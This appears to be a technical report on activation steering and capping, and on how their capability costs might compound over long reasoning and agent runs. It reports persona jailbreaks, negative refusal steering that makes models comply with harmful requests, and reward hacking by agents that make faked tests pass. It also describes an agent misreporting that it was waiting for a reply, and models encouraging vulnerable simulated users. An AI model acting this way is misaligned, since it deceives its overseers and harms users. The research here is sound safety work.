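# How activation interventions affect long reasoning and agentic tasks, and what remains untested

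## What an activation intervention does, and why task length matters

A large language model takes a piece of text and produces the next token, which is a short word or part of one. An *activation intervention* changes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while doing this, but leaves its trained weights unchanged. Researchers have used these interventions to make models refuse harmful requests, reduce false statements and control a model's persona. The method is attractive because it needs no retraining and an operator can switch it off at any time.

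An activation intervention may damage the model's other abilities. Researchers usually measure this damage, called *capability cost*, with single-turn benchmarks, in which a model gets one prompt and gives one scored answer. But deployed models now reason for thousands of tokens before answering and operate software through tools for hundreds of steps. An intervention that barely harms performance on a single answer may or may not do considerable harm over a run of that length, depending partly on how the model carries information from one token to the next.

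### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen layers. For each token in the text, the model keeps a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the newest position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

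Layers move information between positions through attention. A layer uses the residual stream at each position to compute a query, a key and a value, which are all shorter vectors. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and converts the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, so tokens that match better contribute more.

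The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a *KV cache* and reuses them. The model first fills the cache for the whole prompt, then computes one new key and one new value at each layer for every token it generates (*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, 2026). When it processes a new token, its information from earlier steps therefore comes from the text and the cache.

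### Computing a steering vector and applying it

Most activation interventions use a *steering vector*, a direction in activation space that goes with some behaviour. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, computed one for refusal in the standard way. They took 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, ran them through a model, and recorded the residual stream at one layer and one token position near the end of each prompt. They averaged the recordings within each set and subtracted:

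v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

What the two sets have in common mostly cancels out, but the steering vector can still include differences between them other than the intended behaviour.

*Activation addition* puts the vector into the residual stream h at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. Cheng and colleagues used positive values to make a model refuse harmless requests and negative values to make it comply with harmful ones. Strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the effect of a given α depends on the length of v and the size of h before steering. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) address this by stating the strength relative to the typical size of the residual stream, and they limit it to values at which the model still writes coherent text.

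*Directional ablation* removes a direction. With v scaled to unit length,

h ← h − (h·v)v

The inner product h·v measures how much of h lies along v. Ablation subtracts that component and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Addition shifts every state by the same amount, while ablation changes each state in proportion to its component along v. *Activation capping* changes the component along a direction only when it falls outside a permitted range.

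Interventions also differ in where they act. Cheng and colleagues add their vector at every token, in the prompt and in the reply. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes an intervention that edits the stored keys and values at a chosen position once, after the model has read the prompt and before generation proceeds. A *gated* intervention acts only when a detector finds a given state in the activations. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) mention existing conditional methods built to keep refusal steering from affecting harmless requests. The choice matters more as outputs get longer. Over 50,000 tokens, an every-token intervention acts 50,000 times, while a single cache edit acts once. A gate that triggers wrongly on 1% of ordinary tokens acts about 500 times.

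### Reasoning traces, scaffolds and trajectories

A *reasoning trace* is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer, and some models have a thinking mode that turns it on or off. An *agent scaffold*, sometimes called a harness, is the program that runs a model in a loop, giving it instructions, tool descriptions and the results of its tool calls. A *trajectory* is the complete record of the reasoning, tool calls and results in one run.

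*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows why task length is a problem in itself. An unsteered agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The bad decision came early, and every later turn followed sensibly from it.

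An intervention could contribute to a process like this in three ways. It leaves altered states in the cache, changes words the model later reads, and can slightly raise the error rate of each step.

### Altered states stay in the KV cache

Changing the residual stream at one layer alters the keys and values that the layers above compute from it. The model caches these keys and values, so later tokens attend to them even after the operator switches off the intervention.

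Berg and Kaiser isolated this effect. They built a steering vector for valence from passages about good and bad psychological states. A model then wrote short passages, without steering, about two places with meaningless names such as "Zone K7". The researchers ran the finished transcript through the model again to build a new cache, adding the vector at the tokens that belonged to one of the zones. They then turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was the same in every condition and only the cache differed. The model's preference still shifted with the steering strength, towards the steered zone when the vector was positive and away from it when the vector was negative. The effect was robust in five of seven open-weight models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

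The outcome here is a choice between two labels, which is very different from debugging a program. One of the checks comes closer to measuring capability. Berg and Kaiser asked the models to repeat an earlier passage word for word, and most did so about as well under strong steering as under weak steering, but Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B got substantially worse at the higher strengths.

An intervention's effect may grow with length. Berg and Kaiser found larger shifts when they steered more of the visits to a zone. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* argues that per-token interventions accumulate across layers and time steps until they degrade the text, and proposes a single edit to avoid this. However, the architecture suggests a limit. Attention takes an average, so if every stored value has shifted by the same amount, the average shifts by roughly that amount whether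 the cache holds a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. A stored state can also influence later tokens only at its own layer or above, so a disturbance can pass from token to token at most a few dozen times before it reaches the last layer. After that, it can keep building up only by changing the generated text.

### Altered words become input

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so steering can affect later output through the text already written. In another version of their experiment, Berg and Kaiser let the model write its passages under steering, then had it process the same transcript again with steering off. The text alone was enough to shift the model's choice. An agent's text also includes tool calls, so steering can change which file it opens or which message it sends, and the result becomes further input.

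Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's own mistakes affect its later work, without any steering. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in very large models. But the accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking mode on stayed level even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh without referring to those answers.

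If that result also holds for steered models, an intervention that causes a few extra mistakes early in a task would lead models that answer directly to make more mistakes later, while reasoning models would be partly protected. This is a reason to run the experiment on steered agents, but it can't replace that experiment because the task is artificial and the models date from 2025.

### Small error rates multiply

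Suppose a task has 200 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of finishing the task is then p²⁰⁰. If p is 99.5%, that chance is about 37%. If an intervention lowers p to 99.2%, the chance falls to about 20%.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99.5% per step | Success at 99.2% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 92.3% |
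| 50 | 77.8% | 66.9% |
| 200 | 36.7% | 20.1% |

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the same formula to show that success falls to a given rate s at a task length of ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of one half, that length drops from about 138 steps to about 86.

A single-turn benchmark would probably miss the change. On a test of 1,000 questions, the difference between 99.5% and 99.2% is smaller than its standard error. An experimenter would need around 5,700 independent questions in each condition for the difference to reach two standard errors. So an intervention that causes "no measurable loss" on an ordinary benchmark could still lose nearly half of the successes on a 200-step task, if the formula holds.

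Researchers currently disagree about whether the formula above holds. Sinha and colleagues introduce it as an illustration, then show that accuracy per step falls during runs of their own task, which violates one of its assumptions. Qwen3-32B got the first step right almost every time, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes by turn 15. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, fitted several curves to the success rates of nine models on four synthetic tasks. The geometric curve, which is the formula above, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet accuracy per step in the longer runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, so the curve can fit tolerably well even where its assumption is false. Mittal's projections to longer tasks are less trustworthy, because they give 42% success at eight steps from a per-step reliability of 0.61,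 whereas the formula gives about 2% (0.61 to the eighth power).

Data on more realistic tasks have supported different conclusions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes results that compare an agent's success with how long the task takes a human. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant failure rate per minute of human time might explain these results, which would give each agent a half-life. Ord dropped that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a better-fitting curve implied that the failure rate falls during a task.

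Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of this kind cannot establish that the failure rate falls. Suppose each task in a collection has its own constant failure rate, high for some and low for others. As tasks get longer, success on the hard ones disappears quickly and the remaining successes come from the easy ones, so the pooled curve flattens as if the failure rate were falling, although it is constant within each task. Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks, which provide information that the pooled curve lacks. For the five frontier models in METR's earlier data release, these runs were evidence against a level or falling failure rate. That conclusion depends on several assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and in the newer release it also depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

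### Agents repair some of their errors

The formula also assumes that one error ruins the task, but agents often notice that a click went to the wrong field and click again. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories they collected from agents using websites and desktop software. The agents fixed 725 of these errors without help, typically within two or three steps. The rate varied with the model, from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the desktop tasks.

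Suppose agents repair half of all errors without taking extra steps. The 200-step task then succeeds about 61% of the time at 99.5% reliability and about 45% at 99.2%. Both rates are far higher than without repair, but they still differ by about 16 percentage points. The formula therefore overstates how often long tasks fail, but it overstates how much the intervention lowers the success rate by much less, at least in percentage points.

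Fixing errors does not always save the task. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents that fixed all their errors completed 60.0% of tasks, compared with 20.6% for those that fixed none and 18.0% for those that fixed only some. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since easier tasks are easier both to repair and to finish. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of agents on business spreadsheets, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% of the financial-model tasks where an error occurred, but passed only 9% of them. Opus 4.6 fixed at least one in 50% and passed 45%. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. They found that 72% of the runs contained evidence against the original error before the failure, and that in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because they looked only at failures, their figures don't measure how often repair works.

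An intervention might also affect how well a model repairs its errors. A model steered to be more agreeable or confident could be slower to recognize that its last step was wrong. Wang and colleagues give a simple mathematical model for exploring this, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 0.05 or returns to clean with probability r. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps with no repair, and about 60% survive with r at 0.25. Solving the same equations with r halved to 0.125 gives about 49% survival, while doubling the error rate instead gives about 43%. Halving the repair rate therefore does nearly as much harm as doubling the error rate, but a test in which the model gives one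 answer and stops would not detect it.

To find out how much an intervention harms performance over a long run, an experimenter would have to measure how often the agent makes errors and how often it corrects them, both with and without the intervention. Zhao's proposed method for unsteered agents would also work here. It involves running shorter and longer portions of the same task, repeating each one many times, and planting known errors along the way to see which ones the agent corrects.

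## Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

Language models can play many characters, but developers train them to answer as a helpful and harmless assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses activation capping to keep a model near this default character. The paper tests capping's effect on harmful behaviour partly in long conversations, but it tests capability only on single-turn benchmarks. Capping might do little harm to capability over a long run, since it changes only activations that leave a permitted range, but these benchmarks don't test that.

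### Computing the axis

The researchers studied three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The questions were meant to bring out character, such as one asking how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A separate language model then judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all.

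For each role with at least ten suitable answers, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all the response tokens to get a role vector. They did the same for 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself, either with no system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself". At each layer, the *Assistant Axis* is then

v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the fully role-played role vectors)

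The Assistant Axis comes from the same kind of subtraction that gives a refusal vector. The higher the projection on the axis, the more the model's state resembles the default assistant rather than the average of the other characters.

The researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the role vectors differ most, without using information about which roles resemble the assistant. In all three models, the leading direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default assistant lay close to the reviewer and consultant end. At the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. So the axis seems to reflect a real pattern in how these models represent characters.

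Position on the Assistant Axis only roughly predicts harmful answers. Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. Models that had moved further from the assistant end gave harmful answers more often, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

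### The capping rule

Lu and colleagues first tried ordinary activation addition, pushing the model towards the assistant end at every token. This made it more resistant to harmful role-play prompts. But Anthropic, the AI developer that employs three of the authors, explains in its summary of the work that constant steering risks harming capabilities, so the researchers looked for a lighter method. Their rule is

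h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the residual stream onto the axis, and τ is a threshold. If the projection is at or above τ, the minimum is zero and h does not change. If it is below τ, the minimum is negative, and subtracting it raises the projection to exactly τ, so the "cap" here is a lower limit.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2. The rule would treat two tokens as follows:

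| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| h before | (3, 4) | (2, −1) |
| Projection ⟨h, v⟩ | 5 | 0.4 |
| min(⟨h, v⟩ − 2, 0) | 0 | −1.6 |
| h after | (3, 4) | (2.96, 0.28) |
| New projection | 5 | 2 |

Activation addition with a strength of 1.6 would have moved both tokens, taking token A's projection from 5 to 6.6 for no benefit.

Capping at a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped a block of adjacent layers, using the axis they had computed for each one.

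### Setting the threshold and the layers

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 samples of the models acting as themselves or in character onto the axis, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those projections. They also varied which layers they capped and how many. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and capability, with caps on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

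Because these layers are late in the model, the cap can directly change only part of the KV cache. In Qwen, it can change the cached keys and values of the first 46 layers, nearly three quarters of the model, only by changing the text.

The 25th-percentile threshold is less gentle than it sounds. According to Lu and colleagues, the average projection of ordinary assistant answers also lies at about that percentile, so the floor sits in the middle of the model's normal range. If that range is roughly symmetrical, about half of ordinary answers average below the floor. Anthropic's summary describes capping as leaving most behaviour untouched, which may well be true, because an answer just under the floor is adjusted only slightly. But over a long reasoning trace, many tokens could be adjusted.

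The percentile is also easy to misread. The default assistant lies near the top of the axis, so its average should exceed far more than a quarter of the samples. Elsewhere in the paper, Lu and colleagues call the 1st percentile a stricter cap than the 25th, which suggests that they count from the assistant end. The direction is worth checking before reproducing the method, because counting from the other end would give a much weaker cap.

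### Effect on harmful answers

The main safety test used 1,100 *persona jailbreaks* covering 44 kinds of harm. Each prompt tells the model to be a character who would go along with a harmful request, then makes such a request. Without intervention, the three models gave harmful answers to the jailbreaks 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the same questions directly.

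Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% according to the paper, or "roughly 50%" according to a chart caption in Anthropic's summary. This is a large effect, but a 60% cut from the starting rates would still leave about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. The language model that judged the answers agreed with a human 91.6% of the time on a sample of 200. It saw only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so the safety measurement also covers only short stretches of text.

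### The capability tests

Lu and colleagues used four benchmarks, with capping at every token:

- IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions (541 problems).
- MMLU-Pro tests knowledge across many subjects (1,400 problems).
- GSM8K consists of school maths word problems (1,000 problems).
- EQ-Bench tests emotional intelligence (171 problems).

They chose these benchmarks because they cover a range of things chat models should do well. They added EQ-Bench because they suspected capping might weaken a model's "soft skills". They found settings that achieved the large reduction in harm without lowering performance, and some settings raised scores slightly. They describe the set of benchmarks as limited and the result as a promising sign.

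Capping might make a model worse at creative writing, because requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end of the axis. The four benchmarks did not test for this.

To compare settings, the researchers added up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks. A 2% gain in instruction following would therefore cancel out a 2% loss in maths, but they also plotted each benchmark separately for the setting they chose.

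In a related experiment that capped the leading principal component instead of the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues switched from the Transformers library to the faster vLLM and found that scores were consistently 2–3% lower. Capping also appeared to reduce capabilities more. They think performance would improve with Transformers. But long agent runs are expensive and usually need a fast library, so a developer would have to find out what causes this gap before trusting a measurement that shows only a small drop in capabilities.

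### What a thousand questions can detect

Any benchmark score is an estimate based on a sample of questions. For a model that answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.0095, or about 0.95 percentage points

The estimated loss in accuracy from capping is the difference between two such scores, one without capping and one with it. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.34 points, so an observed loss must be larger than about 2.7 points to exceed two standard errors. If an intervention truly lowered accuracy from 90% to 88%, the observed loss would be below that threshold about seven times in ten.

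A better analysis compares the two runs question by question, since both answer the same questions. Suppose capping turns 35 correct answers into wrong ones and 15 wrong answers into correct ones. The net loss is 2 points, and because only the 50 changed answers contribute to the uncertainty, the standard error is about 0.7 points. An analyst would probably notice this loss. If capping broke 30 answers and fixed 20, the net loss would be 1 point, or 1.4 standard errors, and the analyst would probably miss it.

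A test of this size can rule out a large loss but not a loss of about one point. A loss that small could still matter a great deal on a task with hundreds of steps if errors compound. But a one-point loss on a maths benchmark doesn't translate directly into a one-point loss per step of an agent's work, and only a test on agents could measure the loss per step.

### Choosing a setting on the questions one reports

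Lu and colleagues chose the threshold and layers using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they reported results. This tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is, because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly lucky. If twenty settings had the same true score and independent errors, the best-scoring one would on average appear about 1.9 standard errors better than it really was. The actual bias is probably smaller, because all the settings were tested on the same questions and their errors would be correlated.

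Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested how well such choices work on new questions. Raj used contrastive activation addition, which adds a vector computed from pairs of opposite answers to the same prompt. The experiments covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj found the strength that changed it most while keeping the loss on each of three benchmarks within a set limit, then tested that strength, without changing it, on held-out questions.

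When the limit on capability loss was 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings that steered at all both kept the change in behaviour and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5. The changes in behaviour carried over well to new questions, so staying within the capability limit seems to have been the main difficulty.

The 37.5% figure probably overstates the damage. Raj's rule requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit on all three benchmarks. If an intervention changes 5% of 1,500 answers and fixes as many as it breaks, its true effect on accuracy is zero. But the interval still reaches about 1.1 points below zero, so the intervention would fail the 1-point limit more often than not. Many of Raj's failures may therefore be due to having too few questions. A developer who wants to show that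 an intervention lowers accuracy by less than one point would need a larger test than either paper used.

Raj also found that settings that stayed within the limits on the three chosen benchmarks could still harm other abilities. The evidence came from GSM8K and WikiText-2, a test of how well a model predicts ordinary text, neither of which was used to choose the settings. This is more relevant to agents than Raj's other finding, because Lu and colleagues didn't test tool use or long reasoning when choosing their setting. Good scores on their four benchmarks are therefore little evidence that those abilities are unharmed.

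Raj also observes that most evaluations of steering concentrate on whether it changes the intended behaviour. Where researchers do check for side effects, the checks usually look like these:

| Intervention | Capability checks | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Capping on the Assistant Axis (Lu and colleagues) | IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, EQ-Bench | One response per problem |
| Contrastive activation addition (Raj) | MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag when choosing the setting; GSM8K and WikiText-2 afterwards | A choice between options, a worked answer, or predictions of the next token |
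| Valence steering (Berg and Kaiser) | Repeating an earlier passage word for word | One copied passage |

### Long conversations without a capability score

Lu and colleagues also studied longer interactions, but for a different purpose. They had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. Without any intervention, the models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, which the researchers call *persona drift*.

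This drift seems to depend more on a conversation's subject than on its length. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. In one example, a jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker who helped with insider trading. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen moved back into the assistant range by itself and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

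To test capping over many turns, Lu and colleagues replayed conversations in which a model had behaved badly, this time with the cap on. Qwen had encouraged one simulated user's belief that the model was becoming conscious, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With the cap, it gave more measured replies. Llama had endorsed another simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, but the capped model recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. These results are encouraging, but the researchers selected the case studies because the original conversations went wrong. They also did not measure capability in these replays, such as whether the capped model still remembered earlier details or could still solve a problem at turn 15.

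The replays also kept the user's messages fixed, which makes the two versions easier to compare. Lu and colleagues report that this did not dramatically disrupt the conversations. But a mistake by the capped model could not change what the user said next, whereas an agent's mistakes do change its later input.

The experiments used no tools or agent scaffolds, and the researchers turned off Qwen's thinking mode. They acknowledge that they tested no frontier models, and recommend repeating the work on frontier models, reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

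The threshold may not carry over to agentic tasks. Lu and colleagues calibrated it on answers to questions about character, but the cap acts at every position, including text that the model only reads. Much of an agent's context consists of code, error messages and file contents. These could fall below the threshold simply because they don't resemble an assistant's reply, and the cap would then alter the model's representation of them. But the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they wrote about code, so the changes might be rare or tiny. A developer could check this with little effort by recording the projections in ordinary, unsteered agent runs and measuring how many tokens the cap would have changed, and by how much.

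### Later tests on coding agents

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested capping on the Assistant Axis in a reasoning model or an agent. The closest study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026), applied capping to a different direction. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

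Meek and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with deliberately faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating. They started from 103 recorded runs, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. The runs included tool calls and long reasoning, lasted up to 120 turns and averaged roughly 80,000 tokens. A language model marked the passages in which the agent was hacking and those in which it declined to. The researchers computed a direction for each kind of passage by comparing those passages with the rest of the same run, then subtracted the declining direction from the hacking direction.

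They then applied

h ← h − v · max(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

to every reasoning token that the model generated. This sets a ceiling on the projection, where Lu and colleagues had set a floor. Their reason for preferring a cap came from the recorded runs. The projection was especially volatile shortly before a hack, which suggested that short spikes might matter more than a steady shift. A ceiling trims the spikes and leaves the other tokens alone.

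Meek and colleagues report that their interventions significantly reduced reward hacking without a correspondingly significant loss of coherence or capability. This is the best evidence so far that capping can work alongside long reasoning and tool calls. It applies only partly to the Assistant Axis, because they capped one layer instead of eight or sixteen and did not apply the cap to the prompt or tool results. The impossible tasks also can't show whether programming ability declined, since an honest agent fails them however well it programs. Measuring that would require ordinary tasks with correct tests.

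The simplest alternative, putting written principles against reward hacking in the prompt, also did well at reducing it, although Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to become less effective over long contexts.

*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions, also tests a text-only remedy. The remedy inserts a short exchange (about 78 tokens) that reminds the model it is an AI assistant and shows it the required output format. This raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four formats that differed from the one in the example, but an exchange with the same structure and no persona reminder worked just as well. A test of capping on agents would need a similar control, such as a cap along a random direction that changes activations at as many tokens and by the same amount, to show that any benefit comes from the Assistant Axis.

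## Long contexts and long conversations

Late in a task, a model often has to use attention to retrieve a small detail from much earlier, such as a file name or a number the user gave at the start. Two experiments from 2026 tested steering over longer text than the usual benchmarks. One measured retrieval from documents of up to 16,000 tokens, and the other followed steered conversations for 20 turns. Ordinary steering did worse in both as the text grew, but neither experiment gave the model a task that ran through the whole text.

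### How steering moves attention

Luo and colleagues studied *query-space steering*, which adds a vector to the queries inside the attention layers instead of to the residual stream. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compare queries with keys separately. In one head, the match score between the current token's query q and the key k_j of an earlier token j is

s_j = ⟨q, k_j⟩ / √d

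where d is the number of entries in each vector. The head turns these scores into weights by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Steering replaces q with q + αr, so each score becomes

s_j + α⟨r, k_j⟩ / √d

Adding the same number to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The weights therefore change only if steering moves some scores more than others. For two earlier tokens a and b, the gap between their scores changes by

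α⟨r, k_a − k_b⟩ / √d

The steering vector acts on attention only through the differences between keys.

Suppose a model is working out a tip and needs the price from the prompt. Let the keys have two entries, leave out √d, and let the query be (2, 0). The table shows the share of attention each token gets under different additions to the query:

| Token | Key | No steering | Add (0, 2) | Add (−1, 0) | Add (−2, 0) |
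|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$15" | (1.5, 1) | 84% | 84% | 63% | 33% |
| "pizza" | (0.5, 1) | 11% | 11% | 23% | 33% |
| "the" | (0, 1) | 4% | 4% | 14% | 33% |

All three keys have the same second entry, so adding (0, 2) raises every score by 2 and doesn't change the weights. Adding (−2, 0), which has the same length, lowers the score of "$15" by 3 and that of "pizza" by 1, and leaves that of "the" unchanged. All the scores are then zero, so this head gives all three tokens equal weight.

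### From a few tokens to many

To see whether this happens in practice, Luo and colleagues recorded attention on ordinary maths, reasoning and instruction prompts. The contexts averaged about 250 tokens, and fewer than 30 of those typically received 80% of a head's attention. They call the smallest group of tokens that covers 80% the *focus set*, and the remaining tokens the *tail*.

They then steered the model with a vector for power-seeking, at a strength of 4, and compared the weights. They counted each head at each generated token as one case. The focus set lost at least 10% of the attention in 31% of cases, and at least 25% in 10% of cases. These losses, which the researchers call *attention rerouting*, became more frequent as the strength rose.

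Almost any disturbance, even a random change to the scores, would tend to lower the focus tokens' share, because these tokens are defined as the ones with the highest weights before steering. The model's answers and an experiment that removed part of the vector are better evidence that rerouting matters.

On 100 school maths problems from GSM8K, power-seeking steering at a strength of 5 lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 75% to 53%. In 11% of its answers, the steered model wrongly described information as missing from the problem. For example, one problem began by giving the cost of a pizza delivery as $15, but the model answered that it couldn't calculate the tip because the cost was missing. A model that had lost track of the relevant tokens would be expected to make this kind of mistake. But such answers can account for at most half of the 22-point drop, so steering must also have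 caused other kinds of mistakes.

### Removing the harmful part of the vector

Luo and colleagues tested a repair that approximately removes every part of the steering vector that affects attention. It deletes the directions along which a head's keys vary most. This protected capability but largely eliminated the steering, even when the deleted directions covered only 20% of the variation. Query-space steering works by changing attention, so a useful repair has to preserve some of that change.

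Their method, *Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections* (SKOP), tries to block only movement from the focus set to the tail. It has three steps:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and, for each head, collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens.
2. Find the few directions that account for 90% of these differences, measured by squared size, and subtract the steering vector's components along them.
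3. Use the corrected vector in the 20% of heads where the original vector lines up most strongly with these differences. The other heads keep the original.

The subtraction is the same operation as directional ablation, except that it changes the steering vector instead of the activations. In the pizza example, the toy keys differ only in their first entry, so SKOP would turn a steering vector of (−1, 1) into (0, 1), which would have no effect on this head. Real keys have over a hundred entries, so the steering vector could still shift attention among the focus tokens.

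The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The truthfulness score measures how well steering worked. The other columns are capability scores, averaged over steering vectors for power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and truthfulness.

| | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | School maths (GSM8K) | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | Following instructions (IFBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 | 26.2 |
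| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 14.5 |
| Query-space steering | 66.1 | 22.5 | 34.2 | 11.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 25.0 |

SKOP keeps nearly all of the effect of query-space steering with much less loss of capability. However, the damage from the other two methods looks worse here than it would in sensible use, because Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximise its effect on behaviour, regardless of capability loss. With contrastive activation addition, the model scores 25% on science questions that mostly have four options, which is about what it would get by guessing. No developer would deploy a model in that state. A rule like Raj's, which limits the loss on each benchmark, would have selected much weaker settings. But SKOP also preserved more capability than query-space steering when the researchers varied the strength, so its advantage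 doesn't depend on one extreme setting.

The repair is also incomplete. SKOP still lowers the GSM8K score by 8.6 points in this model and 12.6 points in Gemma 9B, and even a loss of a point or less could matter over hundreds of steps.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether SKOP does more than weaken the vector. In the 20% of heads that SKOP corrects, they split the vector into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, then steered with each separately. The kept part produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness and 21% of the capability loss. They then scaled the removed part up to the same length as the kept part. The average score on GSM8K and a test of common sense fell from 72.9 to 28.2 with the removed part and to 66.9 with the kept part. The focus set lost at least 10% of its attention in 56.5% of cases with the removed part and 11.8% with the kept part. Since the two vectors were equally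 long, this is good evidence that direction matters and that the losses are more than the result of a random disturbance.

The choice of examples in the first step also matters. The average over four capability tests was 55.5 with a mixture of maths, instructions, common-sense questions and reading comprehension, but 42.7 with reading comprehension alone. Without steering it was 59.6. Luo and colleagues describe SKOP as robust to this choice because 42.7 is still far above the 26.6 that query-space steering gets without the repair. The 13-point gap between the two sets of examples might still matter to a developer building an agent, who would probably want to include code and tool results.

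### Finding a fact in 16,000 tokens

Luo and colleagues then tested retrieval with "needle in a haystack" tasks, in which a model must retrieve a short fact hidden in a long document when asked for it at the end. They steered Llama 3.1 8B to put its whole reply in quotation marks, and measured how often it did so and how often it retrieved the right value.

| Document length (tokens) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
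|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct retrieval, no steering | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Correct retrieval, query-space steering | 99.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| Correct retrieval, SKOP | 99.8% | 99.5% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 88.2% |
| Quotation marks, query-space steering | 88.5% | 82.3% | 65.5% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Quotation marks, SKOP | 84.6% | 82.1% | 79.8% | 76.5% | 71.6% |

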